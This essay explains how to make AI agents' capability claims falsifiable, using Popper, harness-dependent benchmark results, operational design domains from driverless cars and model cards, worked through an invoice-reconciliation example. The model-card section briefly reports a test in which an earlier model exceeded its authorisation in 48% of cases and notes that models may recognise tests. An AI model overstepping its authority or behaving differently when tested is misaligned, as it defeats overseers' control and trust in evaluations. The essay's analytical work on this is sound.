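# Writing falsifiable capability claims for general-purpose AI agents

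## What makes a capability claim refutable

A capability claim is a developer's statement of what an AI agent can do. It is falsifiable if its wording lets someone name in advance a possible observation that would show it is false. An agent is a language model plus the software, tools and permissions that let it carry out multi-step tasks. A general-purpose agent is one that its developer offers for an open range of tasks instead of one fixed job. Developers make capability claims on product pages, in launch posts and in technical reports, and customers, investors and regulators act on them.

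Many claims fall short of that. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes how companies commonly test a system on narrow tasks and then advertise a broad ability such as "reasoning". To address this, a developer can declare the conditions under which the agent works, document the system, report scores on shared tests, or fix the rule for the verdict before anyone runs a check. How much any of these remedies helps depends on what a claim about an agent must contain before a bad result can count against it.

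### The claim on the product page

Suppose the page for a general-purpose agent includes the claim "Handles your small firm's invoices". The job is ordinary bookkeeping, which here means matching a month's supplier invoices to the payments on the bank statement and listing the exceptions: unpaid invoices, payments with no invoice, and amounts that differ.

Suppose a developer claims that its agent handles invoices for small firms, and a customer finds that it paired four of the March invoices with the wrong payments. The developer could reply that "handles" meant producing a first draft for a person to check, or that a firm with forty staff is not small. It could blame poor scans, an outdated version, or the customer's refusal to give the agent access to the bank feed. It could also say that most months go well and March was unlucky. Any of these replies may be true and offered in good faith,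 but the claim is compatible with all of them, and would still be if the agent had got every invoice wrong.

Stanford HAI's guide suggests asking what the developer claims, what the developer tested, and whether the two match. It also separates criteria, which people can measure directly (such as arithmetic accuracy), from constructs, which they cannot (such as intelligence). Nobody has defined what counts as handling in the claim "handles invoices", so the first question has no answer and the claim can't be measured directly, even though it resembles a criterion.

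### The parts of an agent

The line also doesn't specify which system it describes, which is a bigger omission for agents than it first appears. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a harness applied to a model, $\text{Agent}_{m,h} = H_h[M_m]$. The harness is the software around the model, and its work is divided into six functions: turning raw feedback into something the model can read; selecting the instructions, history and memory that go into the model's context; controlling retries, recovery and stopping; converting the model's proposals into real operations; storing memory and files; and enforcing permissions and budgets. The environment and the criterion of success are outside the harness.

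For the invoice agent, the harness determines whether the model receives a scanned invoice as an image or as text, whether the agent may open the bank feed, and whether it stops or tries again after a failed login. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of agents on medical tasks, also defines an agent as a model and its harness, and counts retry rules, stopping rules and output limits as part of the harness.

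These choices change results substantially. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% under a standardised harness and 55.4% under Claude Code, a commercial one, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). The same paper cites swings of up to nearly 48 percentage points for a single model on another software benchmark, while research papers routinely present gains of 2 to 4 points as progress. *Harness-Bench* (2026) also found differences on realistic work tasks beyond coding, where the share of tasks on which the model GLM-5.3 earned full credit varied by 13.5 points across harnesses. No harness was best for all ten models compared, so when a claim doesn't name its harness, readers cannot assume a single best one.

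A claim that names only a model does not specify which agent it is about. "Model M can reconcile invoices" may be true of M in its developer's test software but false of the product a small firm buys, although both contain M.

### "Can" and "cannot"

A claim that names the system is still irrefutable if its verb stays the same. The reason is a point of logic that Popper (1959) illustrated with ravens in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. "There are white ravens" is an existential statement. One white raven proves it, but no observation can contradict it, since nobody can search the whole world at all times. "All ravens are black" is refuted by one white raven, but no number of black ones proves it. Popper held that a scientific statement has to forbid something, which a bare "there is" statement does not do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he rejected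 the rival test, verifiability in principle, partly because it would admit such sentences as "unicorns exist".

Read literally, "the agent can reconcile a month's invoices" is an existential statement, meaning that some run, under some conditions, succeeds. Advertising mostly makes claims of this kind. One success proves such a claim, but no number of failures refutes it, because the next run or a different wording of the request might work. "The agent cannot reconcile a month's invoices" rules out every success, so a single one refutes it. No number of failures proves it, though a long series of them does put a statistical upper limit on the success rate.

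An unqualified claim that an agent "can" do a task is also easy to prove. An agent that succeeds one time in ten will succeed at least once in twenty tries with probability $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. The developer can then publish a genuine video of a successful run.

Most people who say a model "can" do something mean more than that it has some chance of success. Harding and Sharadin (2024) give the best account of this meaning in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*. They imagine a program, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and picks each next word fragment at random. UNIFORM has some chance of producing any correct answer, so on the literal reading of "can" it can do nearly everything. That is absurd, so a capability has to involve reliable success. They add two qualifications. First, a failure in bad conditions does not show that the ability is missing. An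 expert on Ming vases who misjudges one in poor light is still an expert. Second, success can be a coincidence, as when a supposed expert has simply memorised which vases in the collection are forgeries.

They propose, roughly, that a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it "tried". The quotation marks are theirs, and the word implies no inner will. A model "tries" to do X when aiming at X is the best explanation of its output. One behavioural test is to alter the input and check that the output changes if, and only if, the alteration matters to the task. When the task is matching invoices to payments, changing the amount of one payment should change the list of exceptions, but shuffling the rows of the bank statement should not change the matches. Shuffling would expose an agent that pairs invoices with payments by position, which would look perfect when both lists are in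 the same order.

This seems right as an account of ability, but it has two gaps as a template for a developer's claim. First, the full definition requires only that the model reliably succeed under *some* set of background conditions, which brings back the unbounded "there is". A critic who has tried five ways of instructing the model can always be told that a sixth would have worked. That reply is fair from a researcher who wants to know the most a model could do, but it is useless to a bookkeeper. Harding and Sharadin close this gap when they discuss abilities in a particular deployment, where they hold fixed whatever the developer fixes and vary only what the user controls. Second, their convention treats the harness as background to the model. By the same reasoning, the harness of a finished product is part of what is being tested, because the developer fixes it.

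The other gap is that their procedure discards outputs that do not count as attempts. This makes sense for measuring competence, but in a product claim it would favor the seller. An agent that abandons the ledger halfway and writes a summary may not have "tried" to reconcile it, but the firm still has no reconciliation. A product claim should count such runs as failures.

### From "can" to a rate

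Once reliability is part of the meaning, "can" is better written as a number. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of how training changes what models can solve, does this formally: a task falls within a model's capability if the probability of success lies above a set threshold, which separates stable ability from lucky guesses. For the invoice agent the result might read:

> Version 3.1 of the agent, with the model and harness we ship, reconciles one month of supplier invoices for a firm with fewer than 20 employees. A month is a success if the agent pairs every paid invoice with the right payment and lists every exception and no false ones. The agent succeeds in at least 90% of months. If an outsider draws 50 fresh months and the agent fails on ten or more, this claim is false.

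This claim includes a named system, a class of tasks, and a minimum success rate. It also includes a success criterion (the rule for whether an attempt counts as a success) and a decision rule (the rule, fixed before the check, for which results support the claim and which refute it). It still lacks detail on conditions such as scan quality, but a result could now refute it.

The success criterion needs the most care because small differences in it can greatly change the reported success rate. For example, success at processing invoices can be measured per invoice or per month. If an agent gets 97% of invoices right, a firm receives 60 a month, and errors are independent, the agent will get every invoice right in only 16% of months ($0.97^{60}$).

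A refutable claim also states how many attempts the agent gets and how many must succeed. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, distinguishes the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds from the chance that all *k* succeed. An agent with a 75% success rate per attempt has about a 98% chance of at least one success in three attempts, but only about a 42% chance of three successes. A developer could truthfully publish either figure. The firm wants a correct reconciliation every month, and even at 90% per month, it would have only a 28% chance of a full year without an error.

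The criterion also has to measure the right thing. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent ends by announcing that it has booked the flight, but success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. Zhang and colleagues similarly distinguish finishing a run normally with a usable result from solving the task, and they found that the two measures can favour different harnesses. A neat, complete-looking list of exceptions is evidence only that the run finished normally with a usable result. Partial credit raises a related problem, because the set-ups with the best average score in *Harness-Bench* did not always earn full credit most often. As a practical standard, Anthropic suggests that two experts in the field, working separately, should reach the same verdict on the same attempt.

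Reporting a rate involves choosing what capability means. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that every test score is an inference that rests on a theory of capability, usually an unstated one. A plain average treats each case as equally informative. Item response theory, which designers of school tests use, takes into account how hard each question is, and the two methods can disagree. In Jo and Wilson's experiments, one model had the same accuracy on two sets of questions but a lower estimated ability on the easier set. For invoices, the plain average is a sensible choice because the firm cares how many months go right, not how difficult those months were. No choice of average can ensure that the test cases measure the ability the buyer has in mind, which is a separate problem known as construct validity.

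### Fifty fresh months

Moving to a rate brings back a logical difficulty in a milder form, because no finite set of observations strictly contradicts a probability. An agent with a true success rate of 90% could fail 50 times out of 50, with a probability of $10^{-50}$. Popper saw this as a serious threat to his own theory, since physicists plainly do reject probability hypotheses. He answered that they do so by agreeing to treat extremely improbable results as ruled out. Without such an agreement, he pointed out, anyone can explain any regularity as an accumulation of accidents, as when an agent's poor results in March are put down to bad luck.

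He also asked where the line should fall. In physics, moving it changes almost nothing because a gas has so many molecules. With 50 months of invoices, its position matters a lot, so somebody has to choose it before seeing the results.

An agent that truly succeeds 90% of the time has about a 38% chance of failing six or more of 50 cases. Refuting the claim whenever the observed success rate falls below 90%, that is, at six or more failures, would therefore be unfair to the developer. Raising the cut-off to ten failures reduces the risk of wrongly refuting the claim to about 2.5%. The table gives the binomial probability of ten or more failures in 50 independent cases for agents with different true success rates.

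| True success rate | Chance that the check refutes the 90% claim |
|---|---|
| 95% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 2.5% |
| 85% | 21% |
| 80% | 56% |
| 75% | 84% |
| 70% | 96% |

The check is good at catching an agent far below its advertised rate but poor at catching one slightly below. An agent that succeeds only 80% of the time passes more than four checks out of ten. Testing more cases reduces this problem. With 200 months and a cut-off of 30 failures, an agent that does succeed 90% of the time fails the check less than 2% of the time, and the 80% agent fails it about 97% of the time. Lowering the cut-off helps less and makes it more likely that a developer's true claim will be wrongly refuted. At nine failures in 50, that risk rises from 2.5% to 5.8%.

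A claim can survive this check without being established. Nine failures in 50 is an observed rate of 82%, and under this rule the claim stands. To establish the 90% with the same 2.5% risk of error, a buyer would have to see no failures, because an agent at exactly 90% gets through 50 months with at most one failure about 3.4% of the time, which is above that limit. The rule puts the burden of proof on the critic, which seems reasonable for deciding whether an advertisement is false but is probably wrong for deciding whether to let the agent make the payments as well.

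All these figures assume that the 50 cases are independent, which can't be taken for granted with language models. Jo and Wilson stress that these systems' errors are often systematic, with phrasing, settings and surrounding context shifting the results in one direction rather than scattering them. If all 50 months come from clients of one accountant who share an invoice template, a single quirk of that template may spoil every case or none, and the outsider learns much less than from 50 independent cases. The months should therefore come from many firms. They should also not have been used to train the model or adjust the harness, since otherwise the agent may succeed only by having memorised them.

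### Specific, testable, hard to stretch

A claim is *specific* if a reader can tell which system, tasks and conditions it covers. It is *testable* if an outsider could run the check. It is *hard to stretch* if nobody can read it as covering more than its evidence supports or reinterpret it after a failure. A claim can meet one of these standards and fail the others. "Version 3.1 reconciles 90% of months in our internal trials" is fairly specific, but an outsider without access to those trials cannot test it. It is also easy to stretch, since a reader will naturally take it as a promise about months outside the trials.

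Popper listed the ways defenders stretch a theory to rescue it from a bad result: they add a convenient extra assumption, quietly alter a definition, doubt the experimenter, or doubt the competence of whoever derived the prediction. He quotes the chemist Joseph Black, from lectures published in 1803: "A nice adaptation of conditions will make almost any hypothesis agree with the phenomena." The developer's excuses for March are mostly of these kinds. Saying that the scans were bad adds an assumption, saying that "handles" meant a draft alters a definition, and saying that the customer set it up wrongly casts doubt on the experimenter.

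Popper conceded that no wording can prevent such moves entirely, but people can agree on rules about them. Under his rule for definitions, anyone may change one openly, but the result is a new theory that must be tested afresh. An extra assumption is acceptable if it makes the theory easier to refute. "The agent needs scans of at least 300 dots per inch" would qualify if the developer adds it to the claim and accepts a new check on such scans, but "The scans must have been bad" would not.

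Naming the whole system in a claim removes another way to explain away a failed prediction. Logically, the failure shows only that at least one premise was false, not which one. When the prediction is about an agent, the fault may lie in the model, in the harness, or, as Zhang and colleagues emphasise, in the particular pairing of the two. If the claim covers only the model, the developer can blame the harness each time, whereas a claim about version 3.1 as shipped is refuted wherever the fault lies.

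Similar rules appear in the dispute over whether artificial general intelligence has arrived. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) scores definitions of the term by whether they could settle such a dispute, starting from the maxim "a definition that cannot be failed cannot be passed". The maxim concerns definitions, which experiments can't refute, but it applies to the word "handles" with little adjustment. Three of the paper's criteria also apply to capability claims. The range of tasks must be fixed before anyone sees the system's performance. A comparison must identify its comparison class, so "as well as a bookkeeper" is empty without specifying which bookkeepers and what work. A threshold fails if its owner, whoever that is, can change it after the results are known.

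Sometimes the criterion is at fault. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a test that involved booking a flight because it found a loophole in the airline's policy, which served the customer better than the expected answer would have. Similarly, an agent processing invoices could be marked wrong for spotting a duplicate payment that wasn't in the answer key. Aguilera Briones would allow the developer to revise the rule, provided the change is recorded and applies only to later results. The developer may correct the criterion, publish the new wording and ask for 50 new months, but the verdict on the old 50 stands.

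## Declaring the conditions under which the agent works

The 90% claim for version 3.1 doesn't specify the format of the invoices. Suppose the agent gets 98% of months right when the invoices are digital PDFs and 70% when they are scans. Its success rate is about 95% at firms where nine months in ten are digital, 84% where half are, and 73% where only one in ten is. A developer and a critic could both test the agent honestly with different mixes of invoices, and the claim would probably pass one test and fail the other.

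An overall success rate is an average over conditions:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sum_c P(c)\,P(\text{success} \mid c)$$

Here $P(c)$ is the share of the work that arrives under condition $c$, and $P(\text{success} \mid c)$ is how often the agent succeeds under that condition. The agent determines only the second factor, and the first depends on the customer's work. A published rate therefore depends on the developer's test cases as well as on the agent.

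Many safety engineers would go further and say that a performance figure means nothing until somebody states the conditions. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a paper for the security firm Trail of Bits, explains why stating them matters more for software than for machinery. Electrical and mechanical parts fail at random, so engineers can measure a mean time between failures and rely on it elsewhere. Software fails systematically, which means that a particular cause keeps producing the same failure until someone changes the design. If faint scans make the agent misread a 3 as an 8, a firm with faint scans will see that error month after month and a firm without them may never see it, so an error rate averaged over both firms won't predict the rate at either.

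The remedy these engineers propose is an operational design domain (ODD), a statement of the conditions under which a system is designed to work.

### One operator's declaration

The idea of declaring operating conditions comes from automated driving, where the same car may be safe on a dry motorway and dangerous on an icy lane. California's regulations define a car's operational design domain by geographic area, type of road, range of speeds, weather, time of day and any other constraints. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), which covers the company's driverless taxis in the state, addresses each in turn.

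Most of the entries in Waymo's declaration begin with "all". They cover all the types of road that its ride-hailing and delivery services can reach, from freeways to driveways, along with all speed limits, all hours, and all rain and fog. The only entries that restrict the service much are a map of the permitted areas and a ban on driverless operation when there is widespread snow or ice on the road.

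This declaration is demanding because it is so broad. If a car goes wrong in dense fog at three in the morning, Waymo cannot reply that fog or darkness lay outside the domain, as it could if it had listed only favourable conditions. "Everything except snow, inside this map" rules out far more failures than "clear days on main roads", so by Popper's standard it is more informative. The snow clause is weaker because "widespread" is not defined by any measure, and after a crash on a half-frozen street the two sides could argue about whether the exception applied.

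The declaration also covers what the agent does when it meets conditions outside its operating limits. Waymo's driving system is then meant to reach a "minimal risk condition", which is usually a safe stop. It also alerts the trained driver, if one is aboard. This adds a second promise, because the system has to notice that it has left its domain. If a snowfield is outside that domain, a car that keeps driving through it has broken the promise even if it arrives undamaged.

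Waymo also reserves the right to tighten the limits for some or all of its cars at any time, for example around certain road features or in certain weather. That is sensible when operating cars, but in a capability claim a tighter limit could apply only to results obtained after the change, as with any other change of definition.

### How California makes the declaration bind

In California, a company that ignored the domain it had published for its driverless cars would lose the right to operate them. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) sets out the approval procedure. A manufacturer that wants to deploy driverless cars must name the domain in its application to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues a permit only if it is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. To enlarge the area later,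 the manufacturer must file an amended application and wait for approval. A company also needs the Commission's agreement to carry paying passengers.

When Waymo first applied to the Commission, in December 2022, its domain consisted of San Francisco and parts of neighbouring San Mateo County. The DMV approved parts of the Los Angeles area in January 2024, San José and more of the peninsula in March 2025, and further portions of northern and southern California in November 2025. The Commission cleared that last expansion for passenger service in August 2026, almost nine months later. Waymo describes its technology as highly transferable to new environments, but it validates the technology in each new area before running cars there without a driver.

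A declaration of operating conditions needs supporting evidence. The California DMV requires most applicants to certify at least 50,000 autonomous test miles on public roads "throughout the intended operational design domain". The word "throughout" matters because 50,000 miles on sunny freeways would be little evidence of how a vehicle drives in fog. Even 50,000 miles without a failure would rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates worse than about one in 17,000 miles. The state continues its oversight after issuing a permit. Rules described in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* expand collision reporting, require data on miles travelled, and let the department restrict an operator's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions when public safety calls for it.

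Dividing collisions by miles driven gives a collision rate, which Waymo's declaration does not contain. California bases its predictions on both the declaration and the accompanying data.

San Diego's transit authority also protested the latest expansion, because it feared that Waymo's cars could shut down and block streets or trolley tracks. It pointed to a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025. The California Public Utilities Commission found that its staff could not consider the objection at that stage, but the example shows a weakness in any list of conditions. Waymo's declaration has entries for weather, speed and time of day, but none for power outages. People could therefore argue afterwards that a blackout was inside the domain because nothing excluded it, or outside because nobody had thought of it.

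### When the name is bigger than the domain

A product name can also be a capability claim. According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), Tesla marketed its driver-assistance features as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" from May 2021. Its website also said that the system "is designed to be able to conduct short and long-distance trips" without any action by the person in the driver's seat. The cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles then, and the department found that they still could not in December 2025.

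The department filed its accusations in November 2023. After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge concluded that both names were misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in California for 30 days each. The department adopted the findings on 16 December 2025, but it permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot" before the sales suspension took effect. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), avoided both suspensions.

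Tesla disputes the finding and asked a Los Angeles court in February 2026 to vacate the order (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). Car buyers are also suing Tesla over a statement on its website that cars sold since October 2016 contained the hardware needed for full self-driving. In October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out the order that had let them sue as a class (Claims Journal, 2026, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*). The judges held that the plaintiffs could not show that every member of the class had been exposed to the statement. They did not rule on whether it was false, and the case continues.

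The disputed wording, "designed to be able to", has the same flaw as the bare "can", because no number of failed trips contradicts it. The hardware statement is even harder to refute, since the software that would prove the hardware sufficient could always come in the next update. Waymo declares in almost the same words that, outside its limits, its driving system "is designed to be capable of achieving a minimal risk condition". That sentence is no easier to refute than Tesla's, but it differs in that it comes with a map, a list of conditions, a permit that the state can restrict, and a duty to report collisions.

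Tesla declared an operating condition in one word when it added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving". Buyers can now see that the name applies only when an attentive person is at the wheel, which is most of what the earlier name left out. The claim "Handles your small firm's invoices" also omits the need for supervision, and a bookkeeper who takes it at face value may stop checking the agent's matches.

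### Khlaaf's domain for general AI

Driving has an obvious set of operating conditions, but a model that can write a poem, read an X-ray report and reconcile a ledger does not. Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess such a model in general because, without stated conditions, it has too many applications, and so too many risks, for any evaluation to cover. The paper compares this with aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements and have no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf sees no reason to treat AI differently by requiring a way to evaluate a model for every conceivable task before evaluating it for one. A company that wants to use a general model in several fields should assess it separately for each intended use.

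To make such assessments possible, Khlaaf proposes five categories of condition, each with subcategories that an organisation can extend. The right-hand column of the table below applies the categories to the invoice agent.

| Category | What Khlaaf includes | Entry for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field of use, such as health, law or finance | Bookkeeping for small firms |
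| Users | Everyone who uses, builds or is affected by the system, and the role of any person "in the loop" | The owner, the bookkeeper who reads the exceptions, the suppliers |
| Vector | The routes by which data and influence pass through the system: sensors, input data, the model, software, interfaces | Emailed invoices, the bank feed, the exceptions list |
| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, language, national origin and similar attributes | Suppliers' languages and names |
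| Assets | What the organisation could lose, such as data, money and computing power | Cash, bank details, suppliers' data |

The entry for users requires a precise description of the person's role. Khlaaf lists nine roles for a person in the loop, from "corrective" to "warm body", and warns that vagueness about the role hides risk. "A person reviews the output" could describe a bookkeeper who checks every match against the bank statement or an owner who clicks "approve" on a phone.

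The taxonomy needs some adjustment before it can serve a capability claim, because Khlaaf built it to find harm. In safety engineering, a system can do exactly what its makers intended and still hurt someone, so an assessor needs a list of the people and things at stake. The last two categories mostly supply that list. Apart from language, they are little help in specifying when the agent works. Language matters because an invoice in Polish is a different input from one in English. The taxonomy also has no entry for the amount of work, which matters a lot for an agent that must keep track of 150 invoices over a long run without mixing them up.

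The argument from aviation seems right for a buyer who wants one job done, such as the small firm, which has no use for an average over poems and X-rays. It carries less weight for the developer, who sells the agent precisely because customers can use it for work that nobody listed. It is unclear whether anyone can bound such a product at all. An aircraft type also stays much the same from one flight to the next, whereas a developer may change an agent's model or harness between March and April, so a domain for an agent has to name the version.

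### Who watches the edge of the domain

An agent can reliably stop at the limits of its declared conditions only if something reliably detects those limits. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, approach this problem from the tradition of railway signalling and flight control. They argue that testing alone can justify confidence only against everyday risks, and that AI models are too opaque for engineers to supplement the tests, as they normally would, with an understanding of how the system works. They would therefore trust the AI component as little as possible and surround it with "guards" that step in when it misbehaves and are simple enough for engineers to analyse thoroughly.

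Often, though, the guard relies on AI too. A self-driving car must recognise other vehicles before it can check whether it is too close to them, and that recognition requires machine learning. For such guards, Bloomfield and Rushby look for ways to reduce the trust placed in the AI, including diversity (using different systems that back each other up), several layers of defence, explanations, and micro-ODDs (small-scale operational design domains).

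Ordinary code can enforce some limits of the invoice agent's domain, while others depend on the model's judgement. Code can check a file's type, a scan's resolution and the number of files in a folder, and it will give the same answer every time. But the model has to read a scanned invoice to find out that it is in Swiss francs, and it may misread it. If the agent mistakes francs for euros, it will also fail to notice that the invoice lies outside a domain limited to euros. Breaking the domain into small pieces lets a developer see which limits depend on the model. Those limits need separate tests, with invoices that fall outside the domain.

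Some products need more of this than others, depending on what they do. A wrong entry in a list of exceptions is an everyday risk, and a firm can learn most of what it needs to know from a sample of months. An agent that also paid the invoices would need the guards.

### Permission and ability

Two frameworks published in May 2026 come closest to an operational design domain for agents. Both mainly cover what an agent is permitted to do, so anyone who wants to know what it is able to do has to read them with some care.

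The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini, introduces the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. An organisation fills one in for each agent in each workflow, so an agent that reconciles invoices and also answers customers' emails would have two. The profile has seven sections:

- A: the agent's identity, purpose and explicit boundaries
- B: the operating context, meaning the workflow, users, systems, kinds of data, languages and jurisdictions
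- C: which actions are permitted, conditional or prohibited, and which of them need a checkpoint
- D: the technical controls that enforce those limits
- E: the evidence required before release, and before any increase in authority
- F: monitoring, incidents and a log of changes
- G: sign-offs, and the dates and events that force a new review

Sections A and B amount to a domain declaration, although they aren't called one. The organisation must also state which conditions would put the agent outside its intended use, so that its scope doesn't expand unnoticed. Section E ties test results to one system configuration, so that nobody assumes a good result for one version holds for the next.

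The Forum starts from the premise that organisations can increasingly describe what an agent is capable of but lack a consistent way to decide what it may do. A small firm that buys an agent could easily have the opposite problem. It grants the agent access to the bank feed on the first screen of the set-up, but doesn't know how often the agent's matches are right.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates an agent's "action-space" from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of actions the agent can take, which depends on its tools and what it is permitted to do with them. Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself how to reach a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. An agent that can read a ledger but not change it has a small action-space, but it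 may still have a lot of autonomy in how it reads the ledger.

IMDA gives "authority" and "capabilities" as other names for the action-space, which can easily make a capability claim misleading. In this sense an agent "can" update the ledger as soon as it has write access, however badly it does so. An agent may also be excellent at the work but have no access. A report on the invoice agent therefore needs to separate three statements: the firm allows it to update the ledger, it has the access to do so, and it makes the right entries in at least 90% of months. The difference between permission and access matters too, especially for agents that operate a computer through its screen. As IMDA points out, such an agent can do whatever a person could do with the same computer and browser, so it may be able to reach the bank's payment page whether or not anyone meant it to.

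For that reason, IMDA prefers limits that don't depend on the model following instructions. A developer can write "never make payments" in the agent's instructions, or can withhold the credentials that a payment requires. A product page might describe either as "does not make payments". An outsider can confirm that claim by inspecting the set-up if the credentials are withheld, but if there is only an instruction, the claim is a prediction about behaviour and needs a test and a rate like any other.

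Two of IMDA's case studies describe bounded agents. Dayos, an automation company, scored each type of internal IT request by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, on its own. For another 30%, it diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. It doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. At Bank of Singapore, a subsidiary of the bank OCBC, agents draft memos on the sources of a client's wealth. They start only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and people make every decision. Both case studies make clear exactly what the agents may do. IMDA reports that the Dayos agent saves $121,000 a year in licence costs, but not what share of requests it resolved correctly.

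Supervision also changes what a success rate measures. IMDA describes a scale of human involvement, from a person who approves every action to one who only looks at the records afterwards. If a bookkeeper corrects the agent's matches before anyone counts the errors, the resulting figure reflects the work of both, and it would not hold for an agent working alone. Supervision can also weaken, as the World Economic Forum warns, because reviewers tire and over time tend to defer to the system they are supposed to check. A developer who declares "under human supervision" has therefore set a condition that many customers will fail to meet, and can blame that failure if the agent performs worse than claimed.

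### The invoice claim as a domain declaration

Rewritten along these lines, the line on the product page becomes rather long:

> Version 3.1 of the agent, with the model and harness we ship, is designed to reconcile one calendar month of supplier invoices for a firm with fewer than 20 employees. It handles up to 150 invoices and 400 bank transactions, in English and French. It accepts digital PDFs, and scans of typed invoices at 300 dots per inch or better. Invoices can be in pounds or euros, provided the firm pays in the currency of the invoice. The agent reads the invoice folder and the bank feed, and writes only to its list of exceptions. It has no credentials for making payments, editing the ledger or sending email. It runs unsupervised, and a bookkeeper reads the list before anyone acts on it. The agent sets aside any invoice that breaks one of these conditions, names the condition,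 and finishes the rest. If the volume is too high or the bank feed is missing, it stops and returns no matches. Any circumstance not excluded above is inside the agent's declared domain.

This is specific enough that a bookkeeper can tell in a few minutes whether the firm qualifies. Nobody can read it as a promise about dollars or handwritten receipts, and the developer loses most of the excuses for March. The developer said beforehand that a firm with forty staff is outside the claim, and anyone can check the scans' dots per inch from the files. The last line deals with the blackout problem by making the developer bear the risk of whatever it forgot to exclude. Without that line, a long list of conditions could make the claim easier to rescue, since a determined defender will find something unusual in any failed month.

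Parts of the declaration can be tested as written. The clause on behaviour outside the domain is a universal claim, so a single invoice in dollars that the agent matches instead of setting aside would refute it. A single payment from the agent's account would likewise refute the clause on permissions.

The central promise can't be falsified, because "is designed to reconcile" is compatible with any result. The firm learns which invoices to send and what will happen to the rest, but not how many months the agent will reconcile correctly, which is what it wanted to know.

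The claim becomes refutable if we replace "is designed to reconcile" with the earlier promise of success in at least 90% of months, and draw the 50 fresh months from inside the domain. But when the domain is wide, an agent can pass this test while failing completely in one part of it. Two types of file, two currencies and two languages make eight combinations. If each month belongs to one combination and the outsider spreads the 50 months evenly, about six fall in each. An agent that failed on every French scan in euros and did everything else perfectly would fail about six months out of 50. The rule refutes the claim only at ten failures or more, so the agent would pass, even though it would fail every month for a firm in Lille that works from scans.

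A developer can prevent this by promising 90% within each combination, as well as overall. An outsider who wanted 50 months for each would then need 400 in total. If that is too many, the developer can take French out of the domain, which halves the number.

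## Documenting the agent in a model card or system card

The invoice claim now includes operating limits and a promised rate for each combination of language, file type and currency, so it no longer fits on a product page. A developer who wants customers to read all of it together needs a separate document, usually a model card, which is a short, standard summary of a model's intended use, test results and limits.

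The best argument for such a document is that readers misjudge numbers reported without context. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what it is authorised to do. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when run without its production safeguards, while Astra did so in 0%. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution to its change log that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings. OpenAI tells readers to weigh that absence alongside the failures that remain, signs that the model recognises tests, and the limits of monitoring.

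A buyer who sees only the 0% may expect an agent that never oversteps. With the caution beside it, the buyer will want to know how many cases were tested, since even 100 clean runs are compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%. Similarly, how to interpret the invoice agent's 94% success rate depends on whether the developer left out scans because they fall outside the intended use, or included them and found that they caused most of the failures.

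### The nine sections of a model card

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues introduced the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They wanted a record of one or two pages to accompany every released model, because faults in commercial systems, such as face recognition that worked badly on darker-skinned women, had been discovered only after the systems were in use. One of their example cards covers a program that detects smiles in photographs. When the program labelled a face as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, which an overall accuracy figure would have hidden. The card also lists emotion detection as an unsuitable use, because the people who labelled the photographs had judged only how the faces looked.

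The table lists the nine sections that they proposed, with a judgement on whether each can hold a statement that some observation would refute.

| Section | What the developer writes there | Room for a refutable statement? |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence | Yes, about identity: "the shipped product runs version 3.1" |
| Intended use | Purposes, users, out-of-scope uses | Hardly: "intended for small firms" reports an intention |
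| Factors | Conditions that may affect performance, and which of them the developer tested | Yes, about the test: "we tested French scans" |
| Metrics | Measures, cut-offs, treatment of uncertainty | No, but its definitions let other statements be refuted |
| Evaluation data | Test sets, reasons for choosing them, preparation | Yes: "no test month comes from a firm in our training data" |
| Training data | Sources, or at least their broad make-up | Yes, though often only the developer can check |
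| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | Yes, about a past test |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, steps taken against them | Seldom |
| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps in the tests, advice to users | Seldom, apart from admissions such as "we tested no handwriting" |

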